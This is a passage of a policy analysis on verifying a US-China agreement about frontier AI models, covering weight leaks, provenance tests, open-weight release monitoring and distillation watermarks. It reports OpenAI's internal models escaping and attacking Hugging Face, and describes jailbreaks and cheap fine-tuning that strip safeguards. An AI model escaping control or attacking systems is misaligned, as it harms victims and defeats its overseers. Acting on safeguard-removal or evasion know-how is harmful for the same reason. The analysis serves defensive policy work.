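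Both tests suit a company that fears an intruder. But if China suspects the American government of arranging a leak, it will not trust checks run on a computer which that government controls. China and the United States could instead run the checks on jointly secured machines like those that Baker and colleagues propose, with the inspectors helping to choose the random sample. The two sides would still have to agree on who may read the customers' conversations.

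### How leaks have come to light

The best-known leak of weights happened in 2023. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in late February, and within about a week someone had posted it online for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and within days the company's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked it. Both leaks were discovered quickly because the leakers published the files.

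More recent cases involve access or documents rather than weights. Anthropic announced its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and a few members of a private online forum began using it that day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made this public two weeks later, based on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. That wording suggests, but does not prove, that it first heard of the problem from outside.

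One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group still had access when the story appeared, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that Anthropic had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Nobody has reported that the group copied the weights. The incident would therefore not breach a rule about custody of the weights, but it probably would breach the rule that companies must vet anyone who gets a model without safeguards.

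Outsiders also exposed a mistake Anthropic made in March. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*, a default setting had left nearly 3,000 internal documents public, some about an unreleased model, and Anthropic confirmed the model's existence after Fortune broke the story. In July the model-sharing platform Hugging Face detected an attack on its systems, and days later OpenAI revealed that its models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*).

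In all three cases in 2026, a journalist or a victim made the first public report. The sample is biased, since a company that notices an intruder and removes him may never tell anyone. A verifier should still plan for outsiders to discover problems first, and give journalists, customers and other companies somewhere to report them.

No theft of a closed frontier model's weights appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026. This is weak evidence that the weights are safe, because companies have commercial reasons to keep a theft quiet, and California's law requires them to report one only if it leads to death or injury.

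### Tracing a copy to its owner

Suppose police find an unfamiliar model on a gang's server, and an American company suspects it is a stolen copy with some further training. The altered file no longer matches any hash in the register. If the police hand over the weights, the company can compare them directly with its own. If the model is still running somewhere the police cannot seize it, the company can only send it prompts and examine its answers.

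*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use the order of the training data to test whether a suspect model was copied from a company's own. Developers normally shuffle their training texts, and a model tends to memorize texts from late in training slightly better than those from early on. The company measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each text in a large sample of the training data, then checks whether the probabilities rise with the texts' place in the order. Because the order is random, a model with no connection to that training run should show no such trend.

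Even a faint trend can be convincing. With 100,000 texts, a correlation of only 0.02 would arise by chance less than one time in a billion. The researchers tried the test on more than 40 models that others had made by further training open models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, an unrelated model would have had at most about a 1 in 100 million chance of producing so strong a result. The largest of these models had 12 billion weights, so the test may not work as well on a frontier model.

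The calculation is reliable only if the order of the texts was fixed before anyone saw the suspect model. A dishonest company could question a rival's model first and then invent an order that fits the answers. A register could prevent this by recording a hash of the ordered training data when training ends. The company would later show the data to a trusted examiner, who would check it against the hash. Developers guard their training data closely, so they may prefer losing some cases to showing it to an examiner.

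A version of the test needs only text that the suspect model has written, such as posts from an automated social media account. It can work with a few hundred tokens, but the owner has to repeat the last part of the training, perhaps 1%, several times with the training texts in a different order. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, each repeat would take 10²⁴ operations. Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried a method that needs no retraining, but it took several hundred thousand tokens.

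Another test, described in *STEMMA* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), uses multiple-choice questions to which the owner's model consistently gives a wrong answer that unrelated models rarely give. A suspect model that gives many of the same wrong answers is probably related. Across 770 pairs of models, the test identified 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones.

This test needs no training records, so it is useful for a first search. But at that error rate, a search through 10,000 unrelated models would wrongly flag about 100, so an accusation would need stronger evidence, such as a match with the order of the training data. Zhang and colleagues also assume that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade the test, which a thief might well try to do.

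A positive result links two models but does not show how they came to be related. The holder might have stolen the weights, received them from a licensed company, or trained a new model on the owner's outputs. Nor can the result show which employee or country the copy came from, unless the owner had given each copy its own hidden mark. All these tests need the suspect model or text it has generated, and a group that runs a copy in private may never release either.

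### Why nobody can prove that every copy is gone

An agreement might require a company to delete a model, for instance if the company loses its licence. An inspector can check that a particular drive no longer holds the weights by filling the whole drive with random data she has brought, then reading it all back. If every bit is there, the drive has no room left for the weights, unless it has hidden capacity. She can also watch a machine shred the drive. Neither method can detect copies on drives she has not been shown.

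Encryption can make this check easier. If every copy is encrypted with a single key, and the key exists only inside one tamper-resistant device, destroying the device makes all the copies useless, including forgotten backups. RAND's Level 5 controls on access to the weights already forbid spare ways of recovering a key. But the inspector would still have to know that nobody had ever saved a decrypted version of the model or copied the key, which is commonly 32 bytes long and short enough to write on a scrap of paper.

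An honest company has the same difficulty. If it deletes everything and a rival government then accuses it of keeping a copy, it can produce destruction certificates and complete logs, but no document can show that there is no unlogged copy. The Swiss government was in this position after it destroyed the warhead designs from Khan's network. A treaty can still require a company to destroy every listed copy in front of inspectors, and make it an offence to keep another. If a copy turned up later, a provenance test could help show where it came from.

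## Monitoring open-weight releases

Open-weight releases are easy to find because developers post the weights on public websites, usually with their name and a date. Either government can download them without permission.

### From a posted file to a formal notice

The verifier first has to watch the sites where developers post models. The largest in the West, Hugging Face, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Many are adapted versions of other models. Nobody could test them all, so the verifier would start with new releases from developers known to train powerful models, then check large files from unfamiliar accounts. A trillion-weight model takes up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per weight, so the verifier could ignore anything below 100 gigabytes, which would rule out most of the two million.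 But that cutoff would miss a small model that specialised in hacking. China blocks Hugging Face, so the verifier would also have to watch Chinese sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, published its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) says that the American testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on CAISI's own servers and repeated two of Z.ai's published results to make sure they had set the model up correctly. They didn't need Z.ai's permission, and a Chinese laboratory could test an American open model in the same way.

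CAISI finished on 8 July, 22 days after the release. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major release, according to a translation on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). This would warn potential victims earlier, but three days may be too short for a thorough test.

One of CAISI's tests was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Two weeks later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint assessment in which GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the same benchmark. If the threshold had been 23%, the model would have been below it in the first assessment and above it in the second. The agreement would need to specify the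 test software, the computing budget and what to do about a score close to the threshold.

The verifier then works out who published the model and from which country, and notifies that country's government, perhaps through the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to open. The notice could include a link, the file's hash and the test results, so that the accused government could download the same file and repeat the test. This makes publication the easiest breach to prove. The two sides could still disagree about the threshold, but nobody would need to access a company's logs or reveal an intelligence source.

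Once a government has proof of the breach, it can do little more than fine the publisher and order the page taken down. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the Centre for Future Generations, says open models come with "no undo button". GLM-5.2 had been publicly available to download for three weeks by the time CAISI finished testing it.

### Inspecting a model before its release

In June 2026, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China that open-weight models are an unusually promising subject for cooperation between the United States and China. Researchers anywhere can examine these models, so neither government has to trust the other or build special inspection equipment. Both governments also want their open-model industries to thrive, and a serious incident could turn the public against them. In the United States, CAISI has already examined DeepSeek's models, and a think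 tank affiliated with the Chinese government has evaluated 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks.

Loke and Casper suggest starting with a technical working group, which might later agree on standards for high-risk open models. They acknowledge that either side may be tempted to use safety standards against the other's companies.

Their argument works well for models that are already public. Before the developer publishes the weights, however, inspectors need either the developer's cooperation or the sealed hardware that Scher and Thiergart describe, as they would for any closed model. They can inspect the model without trusting the developer only after the weights are public, when it is too late to stop the release.

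Developers can leave time for testing by offering remote access before they publish the weights. Moonshot, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3 this way on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. In one of ten attempts, the model completed an attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It never achieved ExploitBench's most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

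The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability relied on ExploitBench alone, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models. UK AISI planned further tests once the weights were public, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

An agreement could require this interval and make it longer. Moonshot's schedule allowed 11 days, and CAISI needed 22 days to test GLM-5.2 even with the weights, so 30 days seems a reasonable minimum. Developers would object that a competitor could overtake them during the delay, since Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 at hacking only a month after GLM-5.2 came out. The agreement would also have to let the developer's home government stop the release of a model that failed the test, because otherwise testing would only give potential victims a few weeks' warning.

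### Anonymous uploads, third countries and later training

Someone can also publish a model anonymously through a file-sharing network, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023. The verifier then has the weights and can compare them with those of registered models. A match identifies the original developer but not the uploader, who could be the developer itself avoiding the rules. If the uploader used Hugging Face, the platform may have account records, but it is an American company, so China would have to rely on the United States to obtain them. A file that matches no registered model could be an undeclared model or the work of a developer in a country that has not made the promise.

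Publication through a third country creates a different problem. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model at home and transfers it to a subsidiary in Singapore, which then posts it on Hugging Face. If responsibility depends on where the publisher is, neither China nor the United States has broken its promise. The agreement could instead make each state responsible for any covered model trained by a company under its control, wherever the weights first appear. China's new export register could then provide evidence of the transfer. If an independent French developer published a covered model, the two governments could ask France to act or pressure the platforms, but France would not have breached an agreement it hadn't joined.

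A model may also cross the threshold after its release, as the hypothetical model Cedar did. So the verifier would have to retest old models with the latest tools and some further training. New uses can emerge quickly. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, reported an experiment with GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2 (summarised on the group's page *Open-weight models*). For six releases of the Firefox browser, the model built working attacks from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, for about $1,000 each.

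Whoever did the further training is the obvious person to hold responsible, but that person may be hard to find. European rules are a poor precedent because, as Gomes points out, they place duties on people who modify a model only if the modification is significant, and removing safeguards takes very little computation. A verifier could retest the ten strongest open models and the most downloaded adapted versions every three months, though it would miss some.

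### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models determines how long a level of ability stays out of public hands. Epoch AI measured this lag with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the last date when the leading closed model was not clearly better. The gap averaged four months.

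Epoch's standard for catching up was generous. It repeatedly drew the benchmark scores at random and recalculated the index, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's actual score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. Epoch warns that both figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and companies do not always release their best closed models.

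CAISI's method borrows from the statistics of school exams. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI (2026) applied this method to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, some of them not public. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks suggested a lag of only two months. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, which means its odds of solving a task were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

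In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as a closed model released six months earlier, and to match one released four months earlier at hacking. UK AISI and Epoch have also measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking.

| Measurement | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter standard |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | About 8 months |
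| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of benchmarks probably explains part of the difference between Epoch and CAISI. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. For a promise about cyberattacks, the hacking figures matter most, but they show different trends. UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier open models, so by its measurements the gap had narrowed by July. The October figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which used GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. The gap may have widened since July, or Epoch may measure it differently.

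### How soon an open release would cross a fixed threshold

The lag between closed and open models gives a rough date for when an open model should match a given closed one. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so a lag of four to eight months would put an equivalent open model between early August and early December.

Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 by mid-September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks without human help. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model at hacking. If the two governments had set a threshold at Mythos Preview's level on the day of Bessent's interview, a publicly released model would have reached it about four months later.

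If the drafters set the threshold higher, it would cover no models at first. With a six-month lag between closed and open models, a threshold that no open model would cross for two years would cover no closed model for the first 18 months. Wherever the drafters put a fixed threshold, custody rules would keep that level of ability out of public hands for only about as long as the lag, unless governments also restricted open releases.

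The lag would probably grow if leading Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, and it would shrink if closed developers slowed down. Because either could happen, a treaty drafter has little reason to expect today's figure to last.

### Whether safeguards survive

A state accused of allowing a dangerous release might reply that the model refuses dangerous requests, a defence that CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 only partly support. The model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building attacks step by step. The safeguards on GLM-5.3 were weaker. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

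These tests used only prompts, but someone with the weights can also retrain the model to comply. CAISI therefore describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. According to Gomes, UK AISI found in 2025 that a few dozen training examples could remove safeguards within minutes, and that methods for making safeguards tamper-resistant were still inadequate. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimated that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards would take a few thousand dollars of computing. That may be more than a hobbyist wants to spend, but it is a small expense for a criminal gang. The Centre for Future Generations adds that users can weaken safeguards by accident when they train a model for a harmless purpose.

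The developer of a closed model can keep its classifiers on its own servers, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. Gomes notes that customers have also removed safeguards from closed models they were allowed to train further. But the developer can shut down a customer's account. Testing without safeguards matters even more for an open release, because the developer can take neither measure for copies that others run.

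### Whether to restrict open releases

People use open models for good reasons. As The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* explains, they can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model and pay less, and no supplier can withdraw it. Independent researchers can also study the weights. Gomes argues that open models are one of the main ways for poorer countries to use advanced AI, since few of them have enough chips to train their own. He expects restrictions to push users towards unofficial sources and foreign providers, where regulators would see less of what users do.

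Open models can help defenders too. In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that such defences could stop millions of other attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, thinks Delangue overstates the benefit. A hospital cannot change its methods within a week, as a criminal gang can. That objection seems strongest for models that can already build attacks by themselves.

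Both governments' policies favour openness. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan endorses open models, and in September Congress advanced a bill that would promote American ones and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*). China's State Council wants an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence, and its draft export rules would give new open releases almost automatic approval. Neither government has an obvious reason to accept limits that would mainly help its rival's developers.

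American courts might also limit what the US government can promise. In *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report, the Commerce Department agency NTIA noted an argument that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, much as some courts have held that it protects open-source code. The agency also observed that American restrictions would leave the risks in place if other capable countries did not adopt similar ones.

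In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) opposes a general ban on open models but wants them to go through the same safety reviews as closed ones. The White House's voluntary framework apparently leaves out open models. He gives the example of Meta, which released Muse Spark 1.1 as a closed model and plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. Publishing the weights is a poor reason to test the newer model less.

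MacCarthy would ban models that fail their review. He answers the objection that published weights spread around the world in minutes by arguing that most people get models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, which American law can reach. He says a ban would push the models underground and make them unattractive to ordinary companies. I think he is right about ordinary companies, but the promise is meant to stop criminals, who are used to working underground and need only one copy. A ban could keep the weights from them if it came before publication, but a later ban would mostly inconvenience people who obey the law.

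MacCarthy also proposes requiring developers to follow American safety rules if they want access to the American market, which could give Chinese developers a commercial reason to submit models for testing before release. The value of this requirement depends on how much American companies use Chinese models. Two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had been investigating that use since April 2026, and concluded in a report published on 20 November that it was already widespread and often hard to track. They cited Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. These companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

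The chairmen are mainly worried about American dependence on China. They compare Chinese models to Huawei's equipment, which was cheap and became common in American telephone networks, until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model is harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The chairmen want the government to find out which models are in use and to support an American alternative. They also accuse Chinese developers of training their models on the outputs of American ones.

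The House report describes a case closer to Bessent's concern. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the chairmen, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China, running on a DeepSeek model. A rule about covered models would have applied only if that model was above the threshold, and by the time of the attack, the attacker could have been using any of the copies already in circulation.

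If the promise covered GLM-5.3 or a model like it, the US government would have to license every American company that had downloaded the weights or tell it to delete them. No inspector could fully confirm that a company had deleted every copy.

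## Detecting distillation

Distillation requires only a model's answers, so a verifier has to look for signs of it in the traffic of the company that runs the stronger model or in the newly trained model.

### How ability passes through text

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the new one the student. The distiller sends the teacher thousands of questions, saves the answers, and adjusts the student's weights until it assigns a higher probability to each token in those answers. Answers that include intermediate steps are especially useful, because the student can learn the steps as well as the result.

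Distillation doesn't take much text. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model with 14 billion weights solve 5,000 maths problems, then trained a three-billion-weight student model on the 2,352 solutions that passed a quality check. The student's score on a separate set of school maths problems rose from 64.5% to 79.9%. The student received only text, so the teacher's weights never had to leave their server.

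Controls on weights do little against distillation. Even the check that Rinberg and colleagues designed to detect hidden data would pass every answer, because the server produced each one in the normal way.

Distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips, but it can preserve selected skills in a smaller model that costs less to run, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story. The student model must also be able to learn from the teacher's outputs. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) trained 24 kinds of student on the same teacher's maths solutions. The smallest, with 135 million weights, then solved between 1% and 2% of the school maths problems, while the best, which were probably good at maths already, solved about 90%.

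Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that students are also unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop the teacher from helping with weapons or hacking. A distiller has little use for the teacher's refusals and can leave them out of the training data.

People disagree about how long the gains from distillation last. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers keep the gains from each new generation of American models they distil. Both could be right if a developer that stopped distilling kept the abilities it had gained but fell behind later models.

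### What the provider can see

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three distillation campaigns had together made more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main abilities sought | Clues to who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
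| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Metadata, and timing that matched the company's product plans |

That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach without distilling anything. Anthropic therefore looked for connections between accounts. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Tens of thousands of variations on a request for expert data analysis, sent from hundreds of accounts, look unusual even though a single request looks ordinary. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

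Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence, partly because other firms had seen the same activity. But its post describes the clues without including the underlying logs. Anthropic also competes with all three companies and supports American chip export controls, so a Chinese official would have good reason to ask for the logs. Anthropic could reasonably refuse, because they contain customers' data and would show distillers how it caught them.

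Other American companies have reported similar activity. According to Just Security, Google documented attempts against its Gemini models, and Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024.

These methods work best against large campaigns. The TextSeal experiment used 5,000 questions, about as many as eight average accounts in Anthropic's investigation sent together. A criminal group teaching a small model one narrow skill might look like a single busy customer. It would need to start with a fairly capable model, but it could download one.

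### The September advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

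The advisory lists which American models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The targets included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the agencies accepted distillation as a legitimate technique. They objected to the scale and the concealment. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes them calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy.

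China's embassy had called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Chinese officials were more measured in private talks in Chengdu in July, where American officials warned that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. Reuters attributes this account of the talks to an American official, and China's internet regulator did not respond to Reuters.

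The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. The same official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. The government documents encourage distillation in general but contain no order for companies to distil American models. Such an order would be stronger evidence against the Chinese state, although a government can also tolerate a practice it has not ordered.

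Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. A customer who ignores those terms has broken a contract with a company, but that does not by itself mean a government has broken a promise to another government.

### Watermarks that a student inherits

A provider that misses the distillation traffic may still find signs of it in the student model. One method is to watermark the teacher's text by steering its word choices into a pattern that only the holder of a secret key can detect. A student trained on enough of that text picks up a faint version of the pattern.

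TextSeal builds on a watermark that works while the model chooses each token. The software combines the secret key with the last few tokens to compute a random-looking number R between 0 and 1 for every candidate. If the model gives a candidate probability p, the software picks the candidate with the highest value of

R^(1/p)

Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 70% and "large" 30%. If their numbers are 0.5 and 0.6, the values are about 0.37 and 0.18, so the software writes "big". If the number for "large" were 0.9, its value would be about 0.70, and the software would write "large". Over many keys, the software picks each word with exactly the probability the model gave it, but the words it picks tend to have high numbers. Someone with the key can recompute the numbers and check for this. TextSeal alternates at random between two keys, so the same question does not always get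 the same answer.

To test the student, Sander and colleagues showed it the beginnings of the solutions it had trained on and recorded which token it thought most likely to come next. Those tokens had high numbers far more often than chance would predict. The probability of a model with no connection to the key producing such a strong result is about 4 in 10¹¹⁰. The watermark did not make the training less effective, since a student trained on unmarked solutions scored slightly lower, at 75.5%.

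That test needs the student's own predictions and the text it trained on. The predictions are available if the student is open-weight, and the provider may have the text in its logs if it has found the right accounts. Chang and colleagues' test needs only the student's answers to new questions. They feed the answers to a small model of their own and calculate how its weights would have to change to make such answers more likely. They do the same with teacher text marked with the real key and with 999 decoy keys. After removing the changes that all models have in common, they see which key's text matches the student best. If the student is unrelated to the teacher, the real key has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first.

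The detection method was tested on 1,200 student models, the largest with 8.2 billion weights. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 79% of them when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The best earlier method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

Several things weaken the signal. The test did no better than chance when at most a tenth of the training solutions carried the watermark. Its prompts also have to cover the right subject. With the three-token watermark and a false positive rate of 1%, the test detected 83% of a group of maths student models using similar maths questions, but only 4% using requests for computer code. Further training on unmarked reasoning text reduced detection to chance. After that training, a test with access to the student's weights and its original training text still detected 95%, so a verifier has a much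 better chance with an open-weight student than with a closed one.

Another approach is to make the mark easier to learn. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, start from an older watermark that uses a secret key to put half the vocabulary on a "green list", which changes with the preceding tokens, and makes those tokens more likely. Their version uses a small stand-in for the student to find the green tokens that a student would most readily adopt, and favours those. The test counts how often the student chooses green tokens. If it does so a fraction g of the time over n tokens, the chance of a result at least that high from an unrelated model is at most

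e^(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

With 10,000 tokens, a green share of 51.5% gives a probability of about 1%.

In experiments with teachers of seven billion weights and students of three billion, this improved the maths result from 0.09 to 0.01 without reducing the teacher's accuracy more than the older method did. But stronger marks of this kind make the teacher worse. At one setting it solved only 52% of the school maths problems, which paying customers would not accept. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only the answers to suspicious requests. The provider would first have to notice the distiller in its traffic, and the signal fades if much of the training text comes from accounts it did not suspect.

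A thief who has the weights can switch off any watermark that is added as the model chooses tokens, then distil the stolen model in private. Te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (*WoE Wrote It?*, 2026) address this by putting the watermark in the weights themselves. When they distilled a marked model into a student model of a different design, they could still recognise the student's text about 80% of the time, at a nominal false positive rate of 1%.

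Watermarks can't help detect distillation from a model whose text was never marked. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic marks text from Claude models released since August 2026. Fable 5 came out in June, so a student trained on its answers would inherit no such mark. A watermark also wouldn't help much if the distiller used the teacher only to grade the student's attempts, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude, because the student would learn from the grades rather than the teacher's wording.

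### Comparing a suspect with trained controls

A test without a watermark has to estimate how much a model not trained on the teacher's outputs would still resemble the teacher. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, do this by training control models. Their teacher had seven billion weights, and their suspects and controls had three billion each. They used 500 questions. They trained 50 controls on the teacher's step-by-step reasoning and another 50 on reference answers that did not come from the teacher.

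For each question, they measured the probability that each control model assigned to the teacher's reasoning, which gave one typical range for distilled models and another for independent ones. They then scored a suspect model on each question by which range it fitted better, and added up the scores. A single question was weak evidence because the ranges overlapped heavily, but the total scores across 500 questions separated the two groups completely. The test caught every distilled suspect (a true positive rate of 1.0) at a significance level of 0.02.

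The number of controls limits how low the test's p-value can go. If a suspect resembles the teacher more than all 50 independent controls do, the p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. Reaching 0.001 would take 999 controls.

Chen and Du assume that the suspect model's training data included the auditor's questions, and that the suspect was trained by the same procedure as the controls. A foreign company is unlikely to confirm either. The independent controls learned from answers without the teacher's kind of reasoning, which may make them too easy to tell apart from distilled models. An innocent developer might have trained on worked solutions from textbooks or from its own models, and the test would need controls trained on such solutions too.

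All these experiments are far below frontier scale. The largest student that Chang and colleagues tested is about 120 times smaller than a model with a trillion weights. Their largest teacher had 120 billion weights. At a 0.1% false positive rate, they caught only 30% of its students, a lower share than for any of the three smaller teachers, but four teachers are too few to show that size was the cause. Control models would also require much more computation at frontier scale. If each one took 1% of the computation used to train the original model, 100 of them would take as much as training it again.

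The small share of marked text in the training data could be a bigger obstacle. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 26 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. Developers tend to save such material for the last stages of training, where its share would be higher, but outsiders usually can't find out how much higher.

### How many flags would be right

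Suppose a verifier tests 200 models, five of which are distilled from a covered model. The test catches all five but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 195, or about four models. Only about 56% of the roughly nine flags are correct, so a government that treated every flag as proof would make about four false accusations.

A stricter test can be more useful even if it catches fewer models. With a 79% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate, the verifier could expect to find four of the five and flag an innocent model in only about one of every five such searches. Around 95% of the flags would be correct. A second test would also help if it did not make the same mistakes as the first.

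The answer also depends on how common distillation is. If 50 of the 200 models were distilled, the original test would be right about 94% of the time. An American official who thinks most strong Chinese models owe their progress to distillation would therefore trust the same flag much more than a Chinese official who thinks few do. Traffic evidence could narrow that difference, for example if a provider had recorded a distillation campaign by the same developer shortly before the model came out.

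Even a correct flag does not show that the developer broke any rules, because the developer may have bought or downloaded the teacher's answers after someone else collected them.

### Whether distillation breaks the promise

If the promise covers only custody of weights, releasing the teacher's answers does not breach it, because the teacher's weights stay where they were. Whether the student is a covered model depends on its ability, regardless of whether it was distilled, so someone who obtains a student below the threshold has not obtained a covered model, even if a watermark clearly shows where its skills came from. The verifier should therefore test what the student can do before spending much effort on tracing its origins. Distillation can copy one skill without the rest, so those tests should be able to detect a narrow specialist like the hypothetical model Birch.

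Whether distillation breaks the promise also depends on who holds the student model. If China licensed the six companies in the American advisory, they would be authorised holders, and distilling Claude would not put a covered model in non-state hands. The United States could still object on commercial or military grounds. The promise would become relevant if one of those companies published a student model above the threshold.

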